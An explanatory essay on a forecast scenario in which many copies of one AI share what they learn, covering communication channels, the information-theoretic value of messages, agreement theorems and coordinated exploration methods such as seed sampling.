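# Many copies of one capable AI sharing what they learn: how useful the exchange is and what the collective could do

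## The scenario and what the copies share

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often describe many copies of a single capable AI working on different tasks in different places and continually sharing what they learn, so that together they act somewhat like one mind with many bodies. A company that has trained one strong model can easily start running ten thousand copies of it right away, if it has the chips. It is less clear how useful the sharing would be, because the copies start out knowing exactly the same things.

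Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, described the scenario as a choice in a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Richard Sutton*). An AI that gains extra computing power could use it to make itself more capable, or it could spawn a copy, send the copy to learn something on the other side of the planet, and have it report back. Sutton said he did not know which the AI should choose.

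Sutton took the copying option seriously because he thought it would be a huge saving. Every human child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital intelligence could learn once and pass the result to the next one as a starting point. But he worried that a copy sent away to learn might change too much for the original to take it back in. He also warned that what the copy brought back might corrupt the mind receiving it.

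Three months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described an economic version of the idea, which he credits to a conversation with the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In this version, agents do paid work, keep learning on the job, and bring their lessons back to a central "hive mind model". That model absorbs the lessons in batches by distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce what other networks do. The agents could be quite specialised, each with a common core plus the skills for its own job. Patel expects AIs that learn like humans, and that can copy and merge what they learn, within a decade or two.

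In November 2025, Patel argued to Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, that merging should be possible, because humans show that fast learning is physically possible, digital computers are possible too, and one only has to combine the two. That argument seems to establish only that there could be a fast learner that people can copy by transferring a file. Merging two learners that have diverged through different experiences also requires a method, which Sutton was unsure about.

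Patel estimated that human-level learning on the job was another five to ten years away, and Sutskever gave five to twenty years for a system that learns as well as a person. For the most part, researchers in 2026 can study only a simpler system, a language model whose network stays fixed while its copies work.

### Copying forward and merging back

The idea is older than language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered groups of copies made from a single software emulation of a human brain. He called such a group a superorganism if its members would sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Its members would share learning through saved states. An emulation would study what a task requires, someone would take a snapshot of the emulation, and fresh copies of the snapshot would each do a short piece of the work before being deleted.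 The group could also put thousands or millions of copies through different teaching methods, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Shulman adds that regular deletion would stop the copies' values from drifting apart.

This scheme never merges the copies or what they have learned. When a copy is deleted, what it learned is lost, except for whatever the experimenters write down. The superorganism is a lineage that always continues from its best member, and it would work without a solution to Sutton's problem.

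Two years later, in *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) pointed out that earlier writers had imagined uploaded copies sharing the memories they had before they were copied, but with no special way to share new ones. They proposed linking brains so closely that anything one mind can consciously recall becomes available to the others. In the digital version, several streams of thought run at once on one set of synaptic weights, so any change one stream makes is available to all of them. The paper is openly speculative. It is mainly about human brains with a prosthetic extension, and Sotala and Valpola say they gloss over most of the engineering.

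*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the machine learning components for a possible collective of many small learners that share knowledge, running on devices such as phones, robots or Mars rovers. The collective has no centre. Each agent tries to improve its own performance and asks its peers for knowledge when it needs it. This collective is looser than Patel's hive mind, and its members need not be copies of each other. The paper leaves open what the agents should share and when.

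### Weights, copies and context

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the learned numbers (tens of billions or many more) that determine how it responds to any input. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through the same weights and produces a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software samples one from those probabilities. The model's context is everything it has available as input at that point: the instructions, the documents it has opened, the results of its tool calls, and its own reasoning so far.

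A copy is one running instance, with the same weights as the others and its own context. This is close to what philosophers call a virtual instance. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that a copy should not be identified with a particular machine, because successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip serves many conversations at once. *How to Count AIs*, a law article about liability, notes that what looks like one agent in commercial use is often an ensemble of instances of several different models. The scenario assumes instead that each agent is a single instance of the same model.

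In the clean case it is easy to write down what the copies have in common. Let *K* stand for everything the weights hold and *C*₁, *C*₂, … *C*ₙ for the contexts of *n* copies. Copy *i* on its own can draw on *K* and *C*ᵢ. A group with perfect sharing can draw on

*K* ∪ *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ.

*K* counts once, however many copies there are, so everything the group gains by sharing must come from the parts of the copies' contexts that do not overlap. Two copies with the same instructions and documents have nearly the same context, and they would do exactly the same thing if their tokens were not sampled at random. Random sampling can lead their reasoning down usefully different paths. A copy that has spent an hour proving a lemma has a result the other copies lack, even though it has seen nothing new.

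The copies also have the same level of ability, so none of them stands out. Patel observes that people vary enormously in how much they add to knowledge work, whereas the AI models available at any one time are roughly equal. He also points out that once a model matches the best humans, every copy of it does too.

An anecdote in the same essay illustrates what one copy might learn that the others lack. A biologist told Patel that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel uses the story to argue that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small task like this, which may depend on how one lab prepares its slides.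 An AI copy that had worked in that lab for a month would know things that no other copy knew, but most of the other copies would have no use for them.

Sutton made the general point in his interview that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so each agent has to learn the particulars of its own situation. He called this the big world hypothesis. If it is right, the copies will have plenty to report, though much of it will be local.

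He would not accept fixed weights, though. In the systems he has in mind, what an agent learns on the job directly changes its weights, so the copies stop being identical soon after they part. This creates a trade-off that the usual account of the scenario leaves out. Copies with frozen weights remain perfectly compatible and can use each other's notes, but they can learn only what fits into a context. Copies that change their weights may learn far more, but it is unclear whether anyone can merge them again.

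### Senses of "the same AI"

People often call the members of these groups "the same AI", which can mean several things. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, a blog post on AI safety, distinguishes them. Two outputs may come from one pretraining run (the long first stage of training, mostly on general text) or, more strictly, from identical weights. The processes that produce them may share a context, or share activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it reads. They may have access to the same memory bank. During training they may share a reward, or play the same kind of role.

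In practice, two AI systems can have some of these relations without the others. If a developer sets two instances of one model to work on different parts of a maths problem and rewards both for the joint result, the instances share weights and a reward but have different contexts. Models from two rival companies that take turns in one conversation under one reward share the context and the reward but not the weights.

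The scenario requires copies that start with identical weights, have separate contexts, and can communicate through some channel. Shared aims are an extra assumption, because identical weights make similar dispositions likely but do not by themselves give the copies a common goal. For example, the post describes a multiplayer game in which one network plays red, blue and green, with a separate objective for each colour, and training gives the red moves no direct incentive to help green.

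In *The Pando Problem*, Kulveit (2025) describes Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system, and asks whether a clone planted elsewhere, with no connection to the grove, would still count as part of Pando. For AI copies, the genes correspond to the weights, and the roots to the channel that carries lessons between copies. A *collective* here means a group of copies that share what they learn while they work, so instances that answer different users in isolation do not form one.

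### Channels, from narrow to wide

The narrowest channel in regular use is ordinary language, in which one copy writes a message and another reads it. Because both have the same weights, the reader probably understands the words much as the writer meant them, more reliably than a human colleague would. But the message contains only what the sender thought worth including. Sotala and Valpola illustrate this loss with an economist and a physicist. A connection between phenomena in their two fields may be noticed only by someone who knows both fields deeply. The two could find it by explaining their subjects to each other at length, but they would first have to know that the explanation was worth the time.

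Shared memory, a store of text or files that every member of a team can read and write, eases this somewhat. It can hold notes, code, tables of results and whole transcripts. The writer no longer has to guess who needs what, although a copy that needs something still has to look for it. Soltoggio and colleagues describe a dilemma for any collective. If agents broadcast each discovery, everyone gets it at once, but as the group grows the messages pile up and many repeat each other. Asking only when they need something keeps traffic low, but agents can then miss knowledge they did not know to ask for.

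A wider channel lets copies pass activations. As the model reads a token, each layer computes a key, which marks the kind of information at that position, and a value, which is the information itself. The software stores both in the KV cache. At a later token, the model forms a query, compares it with the stored keys, and retrieves the values whose keys match. A copy that shares its cache gives another copy the results of its reading, so the other need not process the text again. Beckmann and Butlin use the example of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that they estimate is at least twenty times smaller than frontier systems. Its prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. They use the figure to dispute the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that little more than the transcript connects one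 step of a conversation to the next, which he thinks is too little for a persisting mind.

Apart from small hardware effects, a model's weights and the tokens it has read determine its cache. An identical copy that reads the full transcript from the beginning will therefore rebuild the same cache. Passing the cache saves that work but adds no fact that the transcript lacks. Information is lost instead when a copy condenses a day's work into a one-page summary.

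As *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* helps to explain, two contexts share activations only for the text they have in common at the start. Copies that branch from one starting text can all use the cache for that text. A copy with its own history cannot add another copy's cache to its own without additional techniques, because the other copy computed those values after different preceding text.

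The widest channel is the weights. The collective can average the updates that different copies have computed from their experience, merge networks that have trained separately, or retrain one network on all the copies' records. A copy that starts later with an empty context then has the lesson without reading anything. Geoffrey Hinton's argument that digital minds have an advantage over biological ones rests on this channel. The change need not touch every weight. Soltoggio and colleagues list compact forms, such as adapters (small sets of extra parameters that adjust a large model) and masks that pick out part of a network. Agents can exchange masks only if they have the same underlying network, which copies do, at least until they begin to change.

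The sizes in the table are calculated from the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, using two bytes for each number in the cache and the weights.

| Channel | What passes | Rough size | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | What one copy chooses to write | 3 kilobytes for 500 words | Ordinary use |
| Shared memory | Notes, files, transcripts | 0.5 megabytes for a transcript of 100,000 tokens | Ordinary use |
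| Activations | The KV cache | 33 gigabytes for the same transcript | Ordinary for copies that branch from one text; experimental between copies with different histories |
| Weights | Updates, adapters or a retrained network | Up to 140 gigabytes, far less for an adapter | Ordinary in training; experimental as a way to pool what working copies learn |

The technique in the last row is common, but the scenario uses it in an unusual way. Developers average updates across many machines whenever they train a large model. Federated learning, in which many devices send updates to a central server but keep their data at home, has commercial applications. Both are part of a designed training process, with data and a measure of success. The hive mind would have to take in whatever its agents happened to learn at work, and Patel wrote in December 2025 that AIs did not yet have a robust and efficient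 way to learn job-specific skills. So most of today's collectives are groups of networks with fixed weights that exchange text.

### What the evidence has to settle

Arguments about the scenario tend to run three questions together, and an answer to one of them can be yes while another is no.

One question is what the copies have to tell each other. If sharing can only add what lies in separate contexts, its value depends on how different those contexts are and how much of the difference is useful to the other copies. The slide-reading copy has a very different context, but little of what it learns is useful to the others. A copy that discovers a bug in a universally used software library has something both new and useful to share. It is also unclear how much copies that have seen the same evidence can help each other just by thinking about it separately.

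Sharing could improve or worsen exploration, because it affects where the copies search next. Soltoggio and colleagues expect it to help, because the group need not repeat a serious mistake that one member has already made, and parallel searchers uncover more of a large space. But copies react alike to the same information, so if they all learn of a promising find at once, they may all search in the same place. Each exchange also makes the copies' contexts more alike, which gradually reduces the differences that make sharing useful.

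Soltoggio and colleagues define two measures of how capability grows with the number of copies: how much better *n* agents perform than one after a fixed time, and how much faster they reach a fixed level of performance. If the list of tasks is fixed, they expect the performance advantage to shrink once the collective has learned every task and the lone agent is catching up. Patel expects diminishing returns even without a fixed list. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their postings and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He guesses that the gains follow a power law in the number of deployed instances.

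Sutton's question requires a stricter comparison than either of these. In the measures that Soltoggio and colleagues propose, the *n* agents have more computing power than the single agent, which accounts for part of their lead. The AI in Sutton's question has a fixed amount of computing power that it can use for copies or for itself, so a thousand copies should be compared with a single system that has as much computing power as all of them combined.

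## Theory: what parties who know the same things can tell each other

Information theory gives a measure of how much one copy can learn from another. Suppose a copy is trying to locate a fault in a machine and can't tell from its weights and context where it is. The value of a message is how much it reduces that uncertainty, averaged over all the messages that might have arrived. A message that is very useful to one copy can therefore be useless to another that already had the fact.

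Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use this measure for people who take turns announcing what they think. Call the unknown thing *W*. Its entropy, *H*(*W*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible answers, measures the uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely answers has three. If *R* stands for everything the receiver has and *M* for the message, the message is worth

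*I*(*M*; *W* | *R*) = *H*(*W* | *R*) − *H*(*W* | *R*, *M*),

which is the uncertainty before the message minus the average uncertainty after it. Information theorists call this quantity conditional mutual information.

Assume for now that the copies are ideal reasoners, which have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. Let *S* stand for everything the sender has. If *S* and *R* are the same, the receiver could have written the message itself, apart from any random choice of words, so the message is worth exactly zero. If they differ, then

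*I*(*M*; *W* | *R*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *W* | *R*) ≤ *H*(*S* | *R*).

The sender makes the message from *S*, so the message can't contain facts about the world that *S* lacked (the data-processing inequality). The term on the right measures everything the sender has that the receiver could not have predicted, and a message can never be worth more than that. The middle term measures only the part that bears on the question, which can be far smaller, as it would be for the copy in Patel's biology lab.

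### A key in one of eight rooms

Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms. A copy that has not searched has 3 bits of uncertainty about the key's location. Another copy searches one room and reports the result. There is a 1 in 8 chance that it found the key, in which case the report removes all 3 bits. Otherwise seven rooms remain, and the uncertainty falls by only about 0.19 bits, to log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. On average the report removes (1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19), or about 0.54 bits.

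A second report on the same room adds nothing, while a report on a different room adds about 0.52 bits, slightly less than 0.54 because the earlier report may already have ended the search. Seven copies that search seven different rooms together remove all 3 bits of uncertainty, since the eighth room needs no search if the others are empty. If all seven search the same room, they remove only 0.54 bits, and six of the searches are redundant. Kong and Schoenebeck show that, in general, each announcement raises the group's public information about *W* by exactly the value of that announcement given all the earlier ones.

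The repeated report has zero value only if the copies search perfectly. If a copy sometimes overlooks a key, a second copy's search is useful, but only to the extent that the two overlook different keys. Copies with the same weights may tend to miss keys in the same kind of hiding place, which would make a second copy's search less useful than a second person's.

### Why copies should find it easy to agree

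Copies could exchange their conclusions instead of their observations, and a theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) describes what should happen if they do. Two people start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before learning anything. Each then gets private evidence and arrives at a revised probability, or posterior, for some event. Aumann proved that if their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their posteriors and trust each other have this common knowledge.

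The proof starts from the set of situations that remain possible given only what is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's evidence divides this set into parts, and her posterior must be *q*₁ in every part, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event over the whole set is an average of these posteriors, so it is also *q*₁. By the same argument, this probability equals the second person's posterior, *q*₂, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

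Critics of the theorem have mostly attacked its assumption of a common prior. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. But no two people have always received the same information. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (*The Complexity of Agreement*, 2005) argues that if influences such as friends or kindergarten teachers made two people's priors differ, they had the same prior before those influences took effect. By this reasoning, only differences in their DNA could have made their earliest priors differ.

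For copies, the regress stops at a definite moment, when someone starts them in separate contexts. Any later difference in their conclusions comes from what they have encountered since then or from random sampling.

Parties without a common prior have to construct one before the rest of the theory applies. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a protocol for *N* such agents. They go through an extra stage, whose maximum length grows with *N*, before they can use Aaronson's method for reaching agreement. Copies of one AI could largely skip that stage.

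Copies of one model do not fit Aumann's assumption of a common prior perfectly, though. A prior in his sense gives a probability to every possible state of the world, and a network's weights may not contain anything so coherent. The same model might give different probabilities for the same event when the question is reworded. The theorem also requires that both parties can take each other's honesty and rationality for granted, so a copy would need to know that a message really came from another copy and that nobody had tampered with it.

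Copies that learn on the job still share a common prior if their weights change only in ways that amount to updating on their experience. They then differ only in their evidence. If training changed a copy in other ways, the copies could no longer be assumed to share a prior. This is part of Sutton's worry about taking back a copy that has changed too much.

### How long agreement takes

Aaronson proved that two people can reach approximate agreement in quite a short conversation. Aumann had not shown how long they would have to talk, and Aaronson had suspected that it might be absurdly long, which would have explained why honest people go on disagreeing. In the simplest protocol, two people take turns announcing their current estimate of some quantity between 0 and 1. After at most 1/(δε²) announcements, their estimates lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, and this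 bound does not depend on how much either of them knows. They need at most 64 messages to agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, and at most 1,000 to agree within 0.1 with probability 0.9.

Aaronson's proof tracks the square of the latest estimate, averaged over all the situations the prior allows. An estimate that uses more evidence varies more from one situation to another, which raises this average. As long as the two people disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, because every estimate lies between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

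The messages can also be short. Each person can compare her estimate with that of an imaginary outsider who has heard the whole conversation but has no private evidence, and announce only "high", "low" or "medium". Each message then takes two bits, and the number of messages still grows only as 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant. For *N* agents in a network where a message needs at most *d* steps to get from any agent to any other, the number grows as *Nd*²/(δε²). If every copy communicates through one coordinator, *d* is 2, and the number of messages needed for agreement grows only in proportion to the number of copies.

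Aaronson sets aside whether the agreed estimate is accurate. He notes that if two people each hold *n* bits of data and want to approximate a randomly chosen function of all of it, they generally have to exchange on the order of *n* bits. Agreeing on an estimate takes far less communication than working out the right one. He also says it seems difficult to prove anything if the shared prior is badly wrong. This matters for copies because they share any mistakes in their common prior.

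### Agreement without pooling

Suppose two copies each see the result of a different fair coin toss. Each copy is asked how likely the coins are to match, and each correctly says 1/2. Neither learns anything from the other's answer, because the other would have said 1/2 however its coin had landed. The copies agree, but they would both know whether the coins match if they had told each other what they saw.

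In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that if the number of possible situations is finite, two people with a common prior who keep exchanging estimates will agree after finitely many steps. But the estimate they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by exchanging their evidence.

In the coin case, learning *X* is worth nothing to someone who does not know *Y*, and a full bit to someone who does. Economists call such pieces complements. Pieces are substitutes when each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and two reports on the same room are an extreme case. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) prove that if the evidence consists of substitutes, as they formally define them, two people who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling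 all their evidence.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove a similar result for any number of agents whose private evidence is independent once the answer is fixed. If each agent's remaining private evidence is worth at most ε bits, a group of *n* agents has left at most *n*ε bits unshared. That is a strong guarantee for two people, but a thousand copies that each have a thousandth of a bit left to share could together be missing a whole bit, which is enough to settle a yes-or-no question.

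Much of the useful knowledge in a large collective probably consists of facts that are more useful together than apart. One copy may know that a program records times in London time, while another knows that the database expects New York time. Neither fact alone suggests a problem, so both copies might honestly report that they have found no bug. The economist and the physicist whom Sotala and Valpola describe were in a similar position.

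Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that cases like the matching coins are rare. For almost any prior, exchanging estimates once is enough to reach the pooled answer. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on an online forum explains why with dice. Two people each roll a die in private and estimate the probability that they rolled the same number. With fair dice, both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they learn nothing. If the dice are slightly unfair, so that each number has a different probability, with six the most likely at 17.0%, a person who rolled a six says 17.0% and reveals the roll.

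This works only if speakers state probabilities to a fraction of a percentage point and listeners can infer the evidence behind them. The reviewer doubts that people can do this, and expects to be unable to infer anything in particular from hearing that someone's credence is now 70%. Copies would have some advantage, because a copy that hears an estimate could consider what evidence would have led it to the same number. But many different experiences could still lead it to say 70%.

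Even an informative estimate may not show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's example, two people know nothing about how biased a coin is, and each tosses it privately before estimating the chance of heads on the next toss. Someone who has seen one head says 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If one person has seen one head and the other has seen one head and three tails, their estimates are 2/3 and 1/3. The average is 1/2, but someone who had seen all five tosses would say 3/7. Aumann's theorem implies that the two people would eventually agree if they kept exchanging revised estimates, but reporting the tosses would be quicker.

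Another example in the review is a good model of copies that may have read the same documents. A coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen independently at random, and each knows which toss it was but not which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both put the chance that the coin favours heads at 90%. Given all their evidence, the right answer is still 90% if they saw the same toss, but about 99% if they saw different ones. If they exchange only estimates, they settle on about 94%, which is a reasonable average of the two cases but wrong in either. They would get the right answer if they also said which toss they saw. A copy that reports a conclusion should therefore say where it got the evidence, so that the others can tell whether ten confident reports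 rest on ten sources or one.

A transcript of estimates alone may not reveal much about what happened, either. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a conversation in which two perfectly rational people say 1/4 four times in a row and then both jump to 3/4. They prove that any finite sequence of estimates could come from rational people, as long as nobody claims to be certain and the other person then disagrees. So an engineer who sees a team of copies agree for several rounds cannot conclude that they have nothing left to tell each other.

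### Reasoners that have not finished thinking

A copy that has spent an hour proving a lemma has something new to tell even copies with the same documents, because real systems have worked out only a tiny part of what follows from what they know. An ideal reasoner would already give probability 1 to any theorem that follows from axioms it accepts, so by the formula above a message containing the proof has zero value to it.

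Information theorists have developed versions of Shannon's measure that allow for this. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of intercepted coded messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages hold a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone who cannot break the code. The paper proposes measuring how much one thing helps to predict another when the predictions must come from a limited set of methods. This measure equals Shannon's mutual information if any method is allowed. When the methods are limited, decrypting a message can increase its usable information, even though the data-processing inequality means that no processing can increase its Shannon information.

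*Data Checklist* (2024), a paper about testing datasets, says more cautiously that processing data creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. That wording suits the copies better, because a copy that decrypts a message learns nothing about the world that was not already in the message, but it saves every other copy from having to break the code.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) tries to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The measure excludes whatever looks random to that observer, such as the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, even though a simple program produced it. By this measure, the order of the data also affects how much the observer can learn. If the same is true of copies reading a shared log, how much they can learn depends on the order in which findings reach them as well as on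 the content.

Suppose that a program has thirty on-off settings and works with only one of the roughly 1.07 billion combinations. Two copies of an AI both have the full source code, so if they were ideal reasoners, they would already know which combination works. If a real copy can do no better than try combinations one at a time, it will need about 537 million tests on average. It can then send the answer to the other copy in 30 bits, and the other copy can confirm it with a single test.

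To see when such a message is worth sending, let *c* be the work that the receiver would need to find the result alone, *v* the work of checking it, and *r* the cost of reading the message. If the receiver has a probability *p* of needing the result, and checks it only when it does, then a correct message saves it on average

*p*(*c* − *v*) − *r*.

Results that take a lot of work to find and little to check are the most worth sharing, because *c* is large and *v* is small. In the example, even a copy with a one-in-a-million chance of needing the setting saves about 537 tests on average, minus the effort of reading one line.

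Easy checking also means the receiver does not have to trust the sender, a benefit the formula leaves out. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis compare a claim of absolute certainty to a claim to have a proof, which a rational listener must accept at once. A real copy can be certain and wrong, so it is much better to send the proof itself. Ideally the checker should be something like a test suite or a formal proof verifier, because another copy has the same weights and might miss the same gap in the argument.

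A report of failure can save many copies from wasting time on the same approach. Identical copies tend to find the same ideas attractive, so an approach that attracted one copy and failed would probably have attracted the others, which makes *p* high. But a bare statement that an approach does not work is hard to check without trying the approach again, and if the sender made a mistake, the others might abandon a good idea. A report is much safer if it includes the input that crashed the program or a counterexample to the lemma, because the receiver can test it quickly.

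Finished calculations also vary in how easily the receiver can check them. If a copy sends the solution to an equation, the receiver can substitute it back in. If a copy sends the output of a week-long simulation, the receiver may be unable to confirm it without running the simulation again, though it can at least check a small sample of the steps.

The neuroscientist Ilya Monosov combines several of these ideas in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026), which models many agents that add to a shared stock of knowledge. In his model, a result already in the stock adds nothing, and a new result counts once, however many agents arrive at it. One agent's tools, explanations or partial answers can also reduce the effort another agent's next question takes. Monosov calls this a toy framework, and it leaves open how large any of these effects are in practice.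 He warns that a group with the same goal, evidence and starting point can pursue many lines of inquiry in parallel and still end up with effectively the same knowledge. The formula for the value of a message implies the same, since copies that have all done the same calculation have nothing useful to send each other.

Limited computing power also weakens the results about agreement. Aaronson showed that reasoners with limited resources can imitate an ideal conversation so well that nobody could tell the difference, and that the work does not grow with the amount they know. But it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For agreement within ε = 1/4 with probability 1 − δ = 3/4, that expression is already about 262,000. Aaronson called the procedure impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) adds that the posterior, which the procedure works out repeatedly, may itself be hard to compute.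 So although ideal reasoners can in theory agree after a short conversation, this does not show that two language models will settle a dispute quickly, and they may do better to show each other their working.

### What the theory predicts

The theory predicts that copies gain from talking in proportion to how much they differ in what they have observed and what computation they have completed. Copies that have read the same page and can each answer a question about it in a few seconds should gain almost nothing from discussing it. Copies that have spent a day in different codebases could gain a great deal, as long as they share their observations and say where they got them. Copies with identical documents could gain just as much if they have spent the day on different parts of a long search, especially one whose results are easy to check.

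The proportion is only rough, because two small complementary facts can be far more useful together than apart. It also applies to differences that exist when a message is sent, so once the copies have told each other everything, another message is useless until one of them observes something new or works something out.

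## Theory: how sharing changes a group's search

Copies that have shared all their data and use the same rule to decide what to try next will all try the same thing. The seven copies that search one room for the key could have all chosen it because they shared everything they knew.

### Same data, same choice

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in simulations of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from the rewards their actions bring. Their agents explore the same unknown environment, start with the same prior and share every observation immediately. The simulations measure average regret, the reward an agent loses on average by not knowing the best course of action from the start.

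A common rule for a single explorer is optimism, which means treating every option as if it were as good as the evidence plausibly allows and taking the best. This works well for an agent alone, because an uncertain option either turns out to be good or soon stops looking attractive. But the rule has no randomness, so agents with the same data make the same choice. In one simulation, agents chose among ten routes that gave a reward only at the last step. All ten had the same expected reward, but the agents were slightly less certain about some. The optimistic agents all started along the most uncertain route, and later agents moved to the next one only after enough others had reported back. It took 100,000 optimistic agents to get average regret as low as 100 agents did by randomising their choices.

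To randomise, an agent can draw one version of the world that fits the shared data and act as if it were true. But if it makes a new draw at every step, it keeps changing course. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy put such agents in the middle of a line of 100 points, with a large reward at one end and an equally large penalty at the other. The agents could learn which end had the reward only by reaching one of them. They wandered back and forth near the start, and adding more agents did not help. An agent that made one draw and never revised it would reach an end, but it would ignore whatever the others found in the meantime.

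Dimakopoulou and Van Roy conclude that a group needs adaptivity (its agents use new data as it arrives), commitment (they carry through plans that take several steps) and diversity (they divide up what there is to learn). Their method, seed sampling, provides all three by giving each agent its own random numbers, called a seed, which it keeps throughout. In the simplest case, agent *k* acts as if option *c* were worth

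*μ*ₜ(*c*) + *σ*ₜ(*c*) × *z*ₖ(*c*).

Here *μ*ₜ(*c*) is the group's current estimate of the option's value, *σ*ₜ(*c*) is the uncertainty of that estimate, and *z*ₖ(*c*) is the agent's own number for that option, which usually lies between −2 and 2. All agents share *μ* and *σ*, which change as data comes in, while *z* differs between agents and never changes. As evidence accumulates, *σ* shrinks towards zero and the agents come to agree.

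Suppose three copies are looking for the best of three ways to speed up a program. Their shared estimates of the seconds saved are 50 ± 12 for method A, 50 ± 11 for B and 50 ± 10 for C. Each copy tests its first choice thoroughly and reports the saving to within one second. The true savings are 40, 58 and 52 seconds.

| Copy | Seed for A, B, C | Values it acts on at first | First choice | Values after the reports | Next choice |
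|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, −0.4, 0.1 | 56.0, 45.6, 51.0 | A | 40.5, 57.6, 52.1 | B |
| 2 | −1.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 38.0, 59.9, 53.0 | B | 39.0, 58.9, 52.3 | B |
| 3 | 0.2, −1.2, 1.4 | 52.4, 36.8, 64.0 | C | 40.2, 56.8, 53.4 | B |

After one round of tests, all three copies settle on the best option. Optimistic copies that add twice the uncertainty to each estimate would need three rounds, because they would all test A, then B, then C.

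These random seeds are convenient, but a coordinator who gave each copy a different option would do better. When three options look about equally good, three copies with random seeds choose three different ones only about 22% of the time, and all choose the same one about 11% of the time. Seeds are more useful when there are too many options to list, or when nobody can assign options to the copies.

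Seed sampling also did best in a harder simulation, in which 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network of 100 points. Optimistic agents had 49.9% more total regret than seed-sampling agents, and agents that made a new draw at every step had 191% more. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) extended the method to neural networks. All the agents learn from one shared record of raw observations, but each adds its own fixed random noise to the rewards. The task was to swing a hanging pole upright on a moving cart and keep it balanced. A hundred agents that explored by taking a random action a tenth of the time never received any reward, while the seeded agents learned quickly and did better as their number grew.

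### What independent attempts achieve and what sharing adds

Copies that never communicate can still be useful in large numbers, because only one of them has to succeed. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The coverage, or chance that at least one succeeds, is therefore

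1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 5%, ten attempts have a coverage of about 40%, and a hundred have 99.4%. Each attempt adds less than the one before. The first adds five percentage points and the fifty-first adds about 0.4.

Monosov uses a formula of this kind in his model of shared knowledge, but notes that it fails when the agents' strategies are correlated. Copies are an obvious case, because a problem may require an idea that their shared weights hardly ever produce. Suppose the model can solve only half of the problems, and each attempt at one of those succeeds 10% of the time. One attempt at a random problem still has a 5% chance of success. But ten attempts now have a coverage of about 33%, and a hundred have about 50%, which is the most that any number of attempts can reach. In the extreme case, where all the copies succeed or fail together, coverage stays at 5% however many there are.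 Whenever *p* varies in this way between problems, using the average *p* in the formula overestimates coverage.

Sharing failures can raise coverage by preventing repeated work. Suppose four copies are looking for the one fix that works among 1,000 candidates for a bug, and each copy tests one candidate per hour. If they all go through the list in the same order, they find the fix after about 500 hours on average. If each uses its own random order and they never communicate, the average falls to about 200 hours. If they also tell each other which fixes have failed, it falls to about 125. Most of the improvement therefore comes from searching in different orders. In a long search like this, reporting failures can at most halve the time compared with random orders alone, however many copies there are, as long as a failure gives no information about the other candidates.

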